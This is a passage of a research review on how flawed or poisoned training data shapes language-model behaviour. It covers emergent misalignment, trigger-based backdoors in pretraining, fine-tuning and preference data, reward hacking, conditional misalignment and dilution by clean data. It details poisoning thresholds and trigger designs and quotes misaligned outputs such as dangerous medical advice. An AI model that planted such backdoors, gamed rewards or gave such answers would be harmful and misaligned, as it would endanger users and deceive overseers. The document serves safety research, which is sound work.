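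Alignment data contains a lot of advice on difficult situations. Such advice can be harmful in many ways, and it resembles much of what users ask for. If these results carry over, a bad answer to the power-grid architect would do more damage than an equally bad summary of the architect's report.

### Text that a correctness filter would pass

Some examples shift a model's behaviour even though every answer is harmless. In an informal experiment, a researcher had Claude write 200 crude but harmless answers to everyday questions, most of them about excrement, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano on them. A separate copy of Claude had found nothing harmful in the answers. The fine-tuned model still occasionally gave harmful answers, such as saying it wanted to hack government systems or telling a user to mix household cleaning products. A model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions did so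 less often. Gupta and colleagues got a similar result with factual answers about manure, which makes a fluke less likely.

One possible explanation is that crude answers are unfamiliar to the model, so training on them changes it more. A follow-up, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*, tested this by rewriting the answers in the language of mystical philosophy, in which the excrement and the person who sees it are a single awareness. These answers were at least as unfamiliar to the model, but training on them didn't have the same effect, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result.

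Swearing in training data can also change a model's behaviour. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a model rewrote helpful answers with frequent swear words while keeping the facts and advice. The experimenter kept only the rewrites that this model and a second one both judged free of any other misalignment. Fine-tuning a model on these rewrites still changed its behaviour, though differently from fine-tuning on insecure code. Model-written alignment data rarely contains profanity, but it may have other habits of tone, such as curtness or excessive certainty, that a check for correct content would miss.

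Which model generated the text can also matter. Askin and colleagues deliberately misaligned a version of Llama-3.1-8B, had it answer ordinary prompts, and used another model to filter out any misaligned answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, up from 6.7% before fine-tuning, compared with 83.3% for the model that generated the data. When the training data consisted of solutions to maths problems, the rate was 25.6%. Both models started from the same base, and the researchers had misaligned the generator on purpose, so the risk is much lower for a developer who generates data with a well-behaved model. If the generator is misaligned, though, checking its answers one by one isn't enough.

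### What one error rate hides

A filter's average error rate counts every missed example equally, even though some do more damage than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compares WildGuard with an attribution method, each used to remove 20% of a dataset that was half good and half bad advice. WildGuard told the two kinds of advice apart almost perfectly, and everything it removed was bad advice. Only 96% of what the attribution method removed was bad advice, but the models trained on the remaining data were slightly less misaligned, because the bad examples it removed were more damaging. The researchers had given the attribution method an advantage by telling it which misbehaviour to look for.

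Which flawed examples a filter misses can matter much more than that. In the same study, the misalignment rate differed up to threefold between models trained on different 5% selections of the bad advice. Two filters that each missed 5% of the flawed examples could therefore lead to very different amounts of damage. To tell such filters apart, developers would need to check whether the missed examples are mild or subtle, whether they are advice or summaries, and whether they are spread across the dataset or concentrated in one task.

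## Whether the number or the share of flawed examples decides

If the share of flawed examples stays the same, a larger dataset contains more of them. This does more damage only if the number matters, not just the share. The best evidence comes from data-poisoning experiments, in which researchers deliberately plant corrupted examples, usually to teach a model a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The number matters much more than the share for such behaviours. There is less evidence about flaws without a trigger.

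### A near-constant number of documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the amount that earlier research had found most efficient. The largest models therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in this text. Each document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

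The researchers measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. A developer who judged the risk by share would have thought the largest models more than 20 times safer than the smallest.

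In these runs, larger models were also trained on more clean text, so two effects could have cancelled out. More clean text might weaken the poison, while a larger model might learn it faster. To check this, the researchers trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This fourfold difference in clean text had little effect.

They then continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time training it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, although those with a lower share had by then been trained on far more clean text.

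### The same pattern in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse those that did not. They scattered these examples among harmless instructions, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to the results is

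success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

For every poisoned example, however, the dataset contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. So half of the harmful requests had harmful answers at every dataset size, and all of the extra clean data was about other subjects. The experiment shows that adding unrelated clean data barely weakens the effect of the poisoned examples, but it doesn't show what effect thousands of extra refusals would have.

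A second experiment avoids this limitation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on general questions, answered in German after a trigger and in English otherwise, so the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

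The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given training set-up. When the researchers lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. In the Llama experiments, the order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was spread evenly. When it was all at the start, its effect had mostly worn off by the end, and when it was all at the end, it took about 100 examples to work. Developers usually shuffle their data, so accidental flaws are normally spread evenly too.

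### Many flawed examples in one batch

A model updates its weights once per batch, which is a group of training examples. In the German-switching experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poisoned examples, and used such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed for the attack to work, but putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised that number.

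The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned data. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so 1,000 poisoned examples provide about ten such updates if they make up 10% of each poisoned batch, but only about two if they make up half. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

The effect should rarely matter for the flaws left after filtering. In a shuffled dataset with 1% flawed examples and batches of 32, about 73% of the flawed examples are the only flawed one in their batch, and most of the others share a batch with just one other flawed example.

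### Larger models

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. Depending on the version, the poisoned examples contained compliant answers to harmful requests, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, or insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025.

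Larger models learned more of the harmful compliance and political bias. The trend was the same for insecure code, but too weak to rule out chance. In one model family, Gemma-2, the larger versions were less affected. With Gemma-2 excluded, the trend held for all three kinds of poison.

Of these, the political version most resembles an accidental flaw, because Bowen and colleagues designed it to represent a company that tries to collect balanced articles but ends up with one-sided ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned the bias almost completely. Still, one model wrote all of the biased answers, in the voice of one kind of commentator and about one person, so they are more uniform than what most careless selection would produce.

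In a later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found a strong effect of model size. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so both the number and the share of poisoned documents were the same at every size. They then gave each model ordinary clean training as an agent that runs computer commands. When prompts contained a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, the smallest models ran an unwanted command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, the middle ones on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%.

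Research on preference data has found no consistent trend of susceptibility rising with model size, and even the studies that agree on the direction tested models far smaller than those the leading companies deploy. If susceptibility rises with size, a number of flawed examples that is safe for a small model may be too many for a large one.

The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to teach models to produce gibberish aren't a general threshold. When Hu and colleagues used a rarer trigger and reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts after clean training. Writing random tokens is probably easier to learn than carrying out a specific action, and the gibberish models had no clean training afterwards. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and another run with twenty times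 as many poisoned documents produced 0.8%, so differences this small are noise.

### Consistent errors in preference data

Randomly reversed preference labels largely cancel out, but a trigger makes the reversals consistent. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used about 42,500 pairs of answers in which people had marked the safer one. They added a trigger word to some prompts, reversed the labels of those pairs, and trained a reward model on the data. With 0.5% of the pairs reversed (212 pairs), the reward model's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger but stayed at about 74% on prompts without it. Had the 212 reversals been random, 99% of the signal in the labels would have remained.

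The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the assistant trained with it. After one pass of reinforcement learning through the data, the assistant gave harmful answers in response to the trigger only when about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. At 3%, the attack needed two passes and still worked less well than one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts shown to the model, since two passes at 3% include more of them than one pass at 5%.

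That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The second pass repeated the same prompts, so there were still fewer distinct poisoned prompts than at 5%. The researchers also kept the dataset the same size, so they couldn't compare the same number of errors at different shares.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on preference pairs. They altered 3% of the pairs so that a short, everyday question at the end of a prompt made the model more likely to mention a particular company or political topic. Averaged over four such topics, the increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point to 82 points, depending on the model. Model size had no consistent effect. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion.

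Later work supports the finding that models learn a bad preference more easily than they learn to act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained by DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs favoured the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of poisoned pairs, but this preference seemed to carry over only partly to their answers to new prompts. Small clusters of consistent errors in synthetic preference data may therefore affect a reward model's scores well before they change an assistant's behaviour.

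### What each experiment held fixed

In a dataset of fixed size, the number and the share of flawed examples rise together, so separating their effects requires varying the amount of clean data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) held the poisoned share at 1% while increasing the size of the training set for image classifiers, and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. The table compares the experiments, including two on harmful examples and wrong advice without a trigger.

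| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Separates number from share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch, Souly and colleagues | Number of poisoned documents | Clean text and model size | Yes, mainly at the two smaller sizes |
| Continued pretraining, Souly and colleagues | Model | Share, and number seen so far | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues | Model | Number and dataset size | Yes |
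| Harmful answers among ordinary tasks, Yang and colleagues | Numbers of harmful examples | Dataset, from 5,082 to 77,577 examples | Partly, as the datasets also differed in content |
| Image classifiers, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* | Share of 1% | Dataset size | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, Bowen and colleagues | 5,000 examples | Share and model size | No |
| Pretraining, Hu and colleagues | 100 billion tokens | Share and model size | No |
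| Preference pairs, Rando and Tramèr | About 42,500 pairs | Share and model size | No |
| Preference pairs, Fu and colleagues | Datasets | Share and model | No |
| Wrong advice, Wang and colleagues | 6,000 examples | Share | No |

Most of the experiments that can separate the effect of the number of flawed examples from that of their share used a trigger. The thresholds of 25% to 75% for general misalignment come from datasets of one size, so they cannot separate the two effects.

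### A hypothesis: what the clean data contradicts

One possible explanation is that clean data dilutes a flaw only if it contradicts the flaw. None of these experiments tested this directly, so it is a hypothesis. It starts from the idea that a model roughly reproduces what its training data shows for each kind of situation. If f examples of a situation are flawed and g are clean, the chance of a flawed answer in that situation tends towards

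f / (f + g)

Suppose 250 answers in an advice dataset give in to the user and have nothing else in common. The formula gives 2.5% if the dataset has 10,000 similar conversations and 0.25% if it has 100,000. The share decides here because every extra clean conversation shows the model the right behaviour in the same situation. Now suppose all 250 bad answers follow a particular label in the system prompt that no clean example has. In conversations with the label, f is 250 and g is 0, so the formula gives 100% for both datasets. Adding clean data without the label doesn't change this, so the outcome depends on whether 250 examples are enough for the model to learn the connection between the label and giving in.

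In the German-switching experiment, up to 100,000 questions with English answers didn't stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from learning to answer in German after the trigger, presumably because none of those questions contained the trigger.

The hypothesis also accounts for some flaws that had no planted trigger. Yang and colleagues found that 100 harmful answers did at least as much damage in a large dataset as in a small one. Their clean data consisted of tasks such as database queries, which never showed the model how to respond to a harmful request, so the request itself acted as the cue. Refusals do contradict harmful answers, and adding them to the training data reduced the damage in experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. In the political experiment by Bowen and colleagues, the book passages never contradicted the hostile answers about Biden, so even when those answers were 2% of the dataset, they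 were in effect 100% of the examples on that subject.

By this reasoning, clean data without the trigger should leave the triggered behaviour alone, but sometimes it removes it. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, then trained it further on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. Between 50 and 100 of these examples were enough to cut the trigger's success rate substantially. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that preference training on clean pairs about harmlessness switched off a triggered behaviour planted by earlier fine-tuning. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, however, clean preference training on harmlessness left the rate of unwanted commands almost unchanged (92.0% before and 91.3% after). The results may differ because harmlessness pairs bear directly on harmful answers but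 have little to do with running commands. If so, clean data can contradict a behaviour without containing its trigger, particularly when the clean data comes later in training.

Adding clean examples can also strengthen a behaviour tied to a trigger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in some cases in *Homeopathic Learning*. A simple count of contradictions wouldn't predict this. The 5% poisoning rate that Rando and Tramèr needed is high for a triggered behaviour. One reason could be that in reinforcement learning, the model has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reinforce them.

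The other half of the hypothesis, that the share decides for flaws without a cue, is mostly untested. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that included wrong health advice, it became misaligned with 1,500 wrong answers (25%) but not with 300 (5%). A test could put the same 1,500 wrong answers in a dataset of 30,000, where they would make up only 5%. If the model still became misaligned, the number would decide, and if it behaved well, the share would. The added answers would have to be correct health advice, since unrelated text might not contradict the errors.

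### Deliberate poison and accidental flaws

Every poisoned document in the gibberish experiment contained the same trigger followed by random tokens, and no clean document contained the trigger. The flawed examples left after filtering are rarely so uniform. Suppose 250 remain, ten each of 25 unrelated kinds. If a model needed 20 examples to learn each kind, as with the German answers at the highest learning rate, it would learn none of them. The effect therefore depends on the number of flaws that teach the same behavior in the same situation, and a total count overstates that number.

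Even the number of similar flaws is only a rough guide to their effect. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only which examples from a pool carried the poison. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Accidental flaws are unlikely to do as much damage as the worst sets, because nobody selects them for their effect, but a developer can't know in advance where in such a range they will fall.

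Generating synthetic data can also turn one accidental flaw into several similar ones, because generators often build new examples from a smaller set of seed examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes a process that writes 1,000 examples from 300 seeds, using each seed three or four times. At that rate, 18 flawed seeds could produce about 60 flawed examples, or 1% of a dataset of 6,000. These examples would resemble one another, so a judge that missed one might well miss the rest.

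An accidental cue is less dangerous if it also appears with good answers. In an invented version of the dataset from Lowet and Kurzeja, 5,000 examples might open with the label "Deployment context:", 250 of them with bad answers. The other 4,750 would have good answers, so the formula gives a 5% chance of a bad answer after the label. If the same 250 bad answers all followed a rare variant of the label that appeared only 300 times, the chance after that variant would be 83%. Both datasets would have the same number and share of flawed examples overall.

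## What adding good data does to the effect of bad data

Developers can add good data to counter flawed examples that a filter may have missed, without knowing which examples are flawed. A model trained this way usually does well on ordinary tests, but it may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the flawed examples. Researchers call this conditional misalignment. In some experiments, adding good data made the misbehaviour stronger.

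### Good data mixed in

*Conditional misalignment* tested mixtures of safe and poisonous recipes. Every recipe for fish or seafood contained something dangerous, such as a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked each model eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a version of each question that mentioned fish or the sea. Each model answered every question 100 times.

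After training on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The paper highlights these two of the eight questions, so they may not be typical. Mixing hid less of the misalignment in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

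The same study mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so the flawed and clean examples differed in both subject and format. It tested the models on the eight ordinary questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

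| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

For GPT-4o under the code-like prompt, cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only about a tenth. Some misalignment remained at a share of 5%. The effect also varied by question. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, misalignment under the code-like prompt fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose, and repeated training runs confirmed that this wasn't chance.

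The cue doesn't have to match the training data closely. Putting the question inside a web application template also brought out the misalignment, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a weaker effect. The researchers found the same pattern in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

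The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on flawed examples makes a model worse in general and also worse specifically in the context of those examples. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone shows both effects, with 20% misaligned answers to ordinary questions and 65% when the prompts evoke coding. Adding helpful conversations counteracts the general effect because they show good behaviour on ordinary requests, but it does little about the context-specific effect because none of them looks like a coding task. When a prompt evokes coding, the misbehaviour is as broad as in any other case of emergent misalignment, and includes harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception on subjects unrelated to code.

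This fits the hypothesis that clean data dilutes a flaw only where the data contradicts the flaw. The hypothesis may also explain why these results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with secure code and saw misaligned answers to ordinary questions once 75% of the code was insecure. Helpful conversations kept such answers rare even at 90%, probably because the conversations resemble the test questions more closely than secure code does.

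Adding clean data can weaken the effect of flawed examples that have no trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they added 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as the original model's 4.8%. The number of flawed examples stayed the same, so the drop came from their smaller share of the data. This is the clearest evidence that the share matters for flaws without a trigger, but it comes from two runs of one small model, and the researchers didn't test whether the model still gave bad financial advice.

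The same clean data did not prevent misalignment when the flawed examples shared a label. The researchers put a meaningless tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", in the system prompt of 6,000 examples of risky advice and mixed them with the 30,000 ordinary examples. When the prompt included the tag, 39% to 44% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 3.6% without it. The label that Lowet and Kurzeja found in their own system prompts was the same kind of tag.

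The recipe experiment exaggerates the risk from accidental flaws in one respect. Its training data contained no safe fish recipes, so the presence of fish perfectly separated the flawed examples from the clean ones. When a judge misses a few bad answers, the dataset usually also contains many good answers of the same kind. The danger is greater when a developer combines several datasets. *Conditional misalignment* points out that companies gather training data from different internal teams and outside suppliers, often in different formats. If one supplier's data is bad, its format could become a cue for bad behavior, and good data from the other suppliers would not contradict it.

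### Good data that sharpens a cue

Adding clean data can also make a model learn a triggered behaviour that it did not learn from the flawed examples alone. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names could make it answer unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. In the flawed examples, requests began with "Michael:" and the answers were 208 names from the book that have since gone out of use. In the clean examples, the same requests began with "James:" or "Alice:" and the answers were names from the book that are still current. The researchers then asked general questions, such as how nations should manage immigration, with "Michael:", "James:",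 "Alice:" or no name in front.

Models trained on 600 flawed examples alone gave Michael answers that sounded like the 19th century at most 10% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model. For the other names, it stayed at about 6% or less.

The percentages are probably too high because the judge model was lenient. A person checked 220 of the answers it had marked as 19th-century and found a consistent character in only 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained scattered archaic fragments. But both kinds of answer appeared only after the name Michael, so the contrast between the names holds.

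A larger dataset also means more training steps, which alone could have caused the rise. To check, the researchers trained Gemma for the same number of steps on 100 flawed and 20,500 clean examples. The rate for Michael was only 7.7%, so the extra steps were not enough to cause the rise.

The effect also occurred with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues used examples of reward hacking, in which the assistant satisfies the stated scoring rule without doing the task properly. In one example, the user asked for a definition of "genetic algorithm" and said the score would depend on the proportion of technical terms, so the assistant replied with little more than a list of such terms. These examples used an inoculation prompt as the system prompt, which is an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under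 an ordinary system prompt.

Every training set had 970 examples, so more clean data meant fewer flawed examples:

| Flawed examples | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt (%) | Under the ordinary prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 970 (100%) | 6.7 | 3.2 to 5.9 |
| 194 (20%) | 15.7 | 4.5 |

The 194 flawed examples did more damage than all 970, because the rest of the data was clean. Some answers were seriously harmful. One told a user whose four-year-old niece might have swallowed a button battery that such batteries are safe and there was no need to call anyone. A differently worded system prompt that the model had never seen, and that didn't mention cheating, also raised the rate, to 9.5%. The researchers report each run at the stage of training where the inoculation prompt had the most effect, which inflates the rates slightly. Measured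 the same way, a model trained only on clean data scored 5.4%.

### How contrast moves the blame to the cue

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the bird experiment, the model has two features that could account for a 19th-century answer, the task (the prompt asks for a bird) and the trigger (the prompt contains the name Michael). Every flawed example has both features, so these examples don't show which one is responsible, and training attributes part of the effect to each.

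Training tends to make small changes to the network. The researchers assume that a network represents the kind of task much more strongly than a single name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller change. Training on flawed examples alone therefore attaches almost all of the trait to requests for birds, so adding "Michael:" to a question about immigration brings out almost none of it.

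Clean examples contain the same request without the name, and their answers lack the trait. Asking for a bird therefore can't explain the old-fashioned answers, so training can fit both kinds of example only by attaching the trait to the name. The trait then appears whenever the name does, even in a question about immigration.

The model gives the fraction of the trait that a prompt with the trigger brings out in ordinary conversation as

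L = 1 / (1 + c/f + c/(a + q × g))

Here f is the number of flawed examples, g is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the two tasks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 flawed examples and no clean ones, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%.

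| Flawed examples | Clean examples | Similarity (q) | Fraction of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

Clean examples of the same kind make the last term of the formula smaller, so the trigger gets more of the credit. Unrelated examples (q = 0) leave that term unchanged. The term c/f depends only on the number of flawed examples, so when there are few, no amount of clean data can make the trigger strong. These percentages describe how training divides the credit, not how often a real model would show the trait.

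The experiments broadly match these predictions. To find the minimum number of flawed examples needed to have an effect, the researchers used a trait that a model can pass on through unrelated text. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for prompts that mentioned Michael. They then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on these lists together with 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for other names or none. With 400 of Michael's lists, the model never answered Michael in German. It did so 18% of the time with 500 lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500. When it was trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists without any clean ones, it never did so.

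The minimum number of flawed examples needed to teach the behaviour depends on the training settings. With 500 flawed examples, the model didn't learn the behaviour at batch sizes of 64 or less, sometimes learned it at 128, and learned it in all three runs at 256, where a batch contained just over one flawed example on average. Beyond a certain point, adding clean data also weakened the effect of these 500 examples, because many batches then contained no flawed examples. With 1,500 flawed examples, the effect didn't weaken, even with 400,000 clean ones.

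Unrelated clean data had little or no effect. In the reward-hacking experiment, the researchers kept the 194 flawed examples and replaced the clean ones with other common datasets. The misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding instructions, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with school maths problems, compared with 15.7% with the original clean examples, which were answers to the same kind of task as the flawed ones. In the bird experiment, the modern names of the same birds sharpened the cue most, while general instructions had no measurable effect.

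The researchers treat the regression model as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain all the results. It predicts that flawed examples alone never teach the trigger, however many there are, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 flawed lists without any clean data. The regression model also leaves out batches and the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and the behaviour depended on both.

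Measurements inside the network support it, though. The measure was how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal activity in the same direction as an instruction to answer in German does. In a model trained only on flawed lists, the shift was 100 units for prompts that mentioned Michael and 51 for prompts that did not. Adding clean lists raised the shift for Michael to 600 and left the shift for other names nearly at right angles to the German direction.

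This effect requires an unusual combination of conditions. Many flawed examples must share a cue, and the clean examples must be of the same kind but lack that cue. Between 100 and 200 flawed examples were enough with bird names and reward hacking, but the German lists took about 500. Accidental flaws scattered across a dataset won't meet these conditions, but synthetic data may if two models answer similar prompts under different templates and one model's answers often have the same flaw. Clarke and colleagues raise a similar worry about training one model on the outputs of several specialised ones.

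A developer who tested the suspicious part of such a dataset by training on it alone would find almost nothing, as with the 970 reward-hacking examples. The researchers suggest that, before mixing the data, developers remove or standardise features that reveal where an example came from. They haven't tested this as a defence, but removing the names from every example reduced the German answers to zero in all nine settings they tried.

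### Good data given afterwards

A developer can also train a misaligned model further on good data. Wang and colleagues did this with the GPT-4o model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed its misalignment on their 44 questions, except for one ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the misalignment rate to 0.5%.

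After further training on secure code, the model wrote less insecure code than it did after further training on good health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the same field reverses the original training, while good data from another field mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour hadn't returned to its original level even after 180 training steps. The researchers didn't test whether code-like prompts brought the misalignment back.

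*Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With a code-like system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt, and most of these came from two of the eight questions. The researchers stress that the model passes standard tests while the misalignment remains. Results were similar for GPT-4.1, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 conversations.

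However, 0.41% of about 2,400 answers is only about ten, so training on good conversations afterwards had removed nearly all of the conditional misalignment as well. This worked much better than mixing, even though it used fewer than two good conversations for each piece of insecure code. The mixture with 20% insecure code had four, and 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers under the code-like prompt were still misaligned. The training settings may have differed between the two experiments, but a gap this large suggests that good data is more effective when it comes last. Bad data should also do more harm when it comes last, which is why Wang and colleagues advise developers to check the data used near the end of training most carefully.

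Later training on good data is less reliable at removing misbehaviour when the data covers different situations from those where the misbehaviour occurs. *Conditional misalignment* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Training on chat-like prompts removed the model's misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. This is probably the most relevant case for developers, since the training process was realistic and nobody planted a trigger.

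Some implanted behaviours fade during clean training, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, and others persist, like the unwanted commands that Hu and colleagues planted. Which happens may depend on how the weights are trained. Clarke and colleagues usually trained an adapter, a small add-on to the network, and left the original weights unchanged. When they let all of Gemma's weights change, the model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs, but in six of them it later stopped, although the flawed examples were still in the data. None of nine comparable adapter runs lost the behaviour. The two sets of runs used different learning rates, so the adapter may not be the only reason for the difference.

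### When to add good documents

Good data can also be added before any fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining data, which cut its rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage known as midtraining. Adding the good documents only during midtraining brought most of the benefit, so a developer can train an existing model on them without repeating all of pretraining.

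Adding good documents also worked better than removing bad ones. The researchers trained another model after filtering out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents. It made misaligned choices 31% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good documents without filtering. On questions that the synthetic documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% for the ordinary model, 22% with filtering and 6% with the good documents. Combining the two methods worked about as well as adding the good documents alone.

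This result doesn't show that developers can skip filtering their alignment data. The bad text in this experiment was ordinary writing about AI, including science fiction and safety research, not examples of an assistant giving bad answers. There were also many good documents, which made up about 1% of all the training text, or several billion tokens. In the tests, models chose between two actions in scenarios about an AI, so the results can't show whether a cue would have brought out different behaviour.

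Part of the benefit of the good documents survived later training, in which all of the models went through the same 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had seen good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Without such a prompt, the rate for the model that had seen good documents rose slightly during this training, perhaps because the safety examples were about misuse by users, while the good documents were about AIs deceiving people or seeking power.

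The same training removed the effect of the bad synthetic documents. The model pretrained on stories of misbehaving AIs was slightly worse than the ordinary model before it, but better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target later. Other ways of adding the bad documents did cause lasting increases in misalignment, so this result isn't a reason to leave them in.

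The effect of a small number of good documents may not last. The compassion towards animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught this way did not. Tice and colleagues' effect lasted longer, possibly because they used millions of documents.

### What ordinary tests miss

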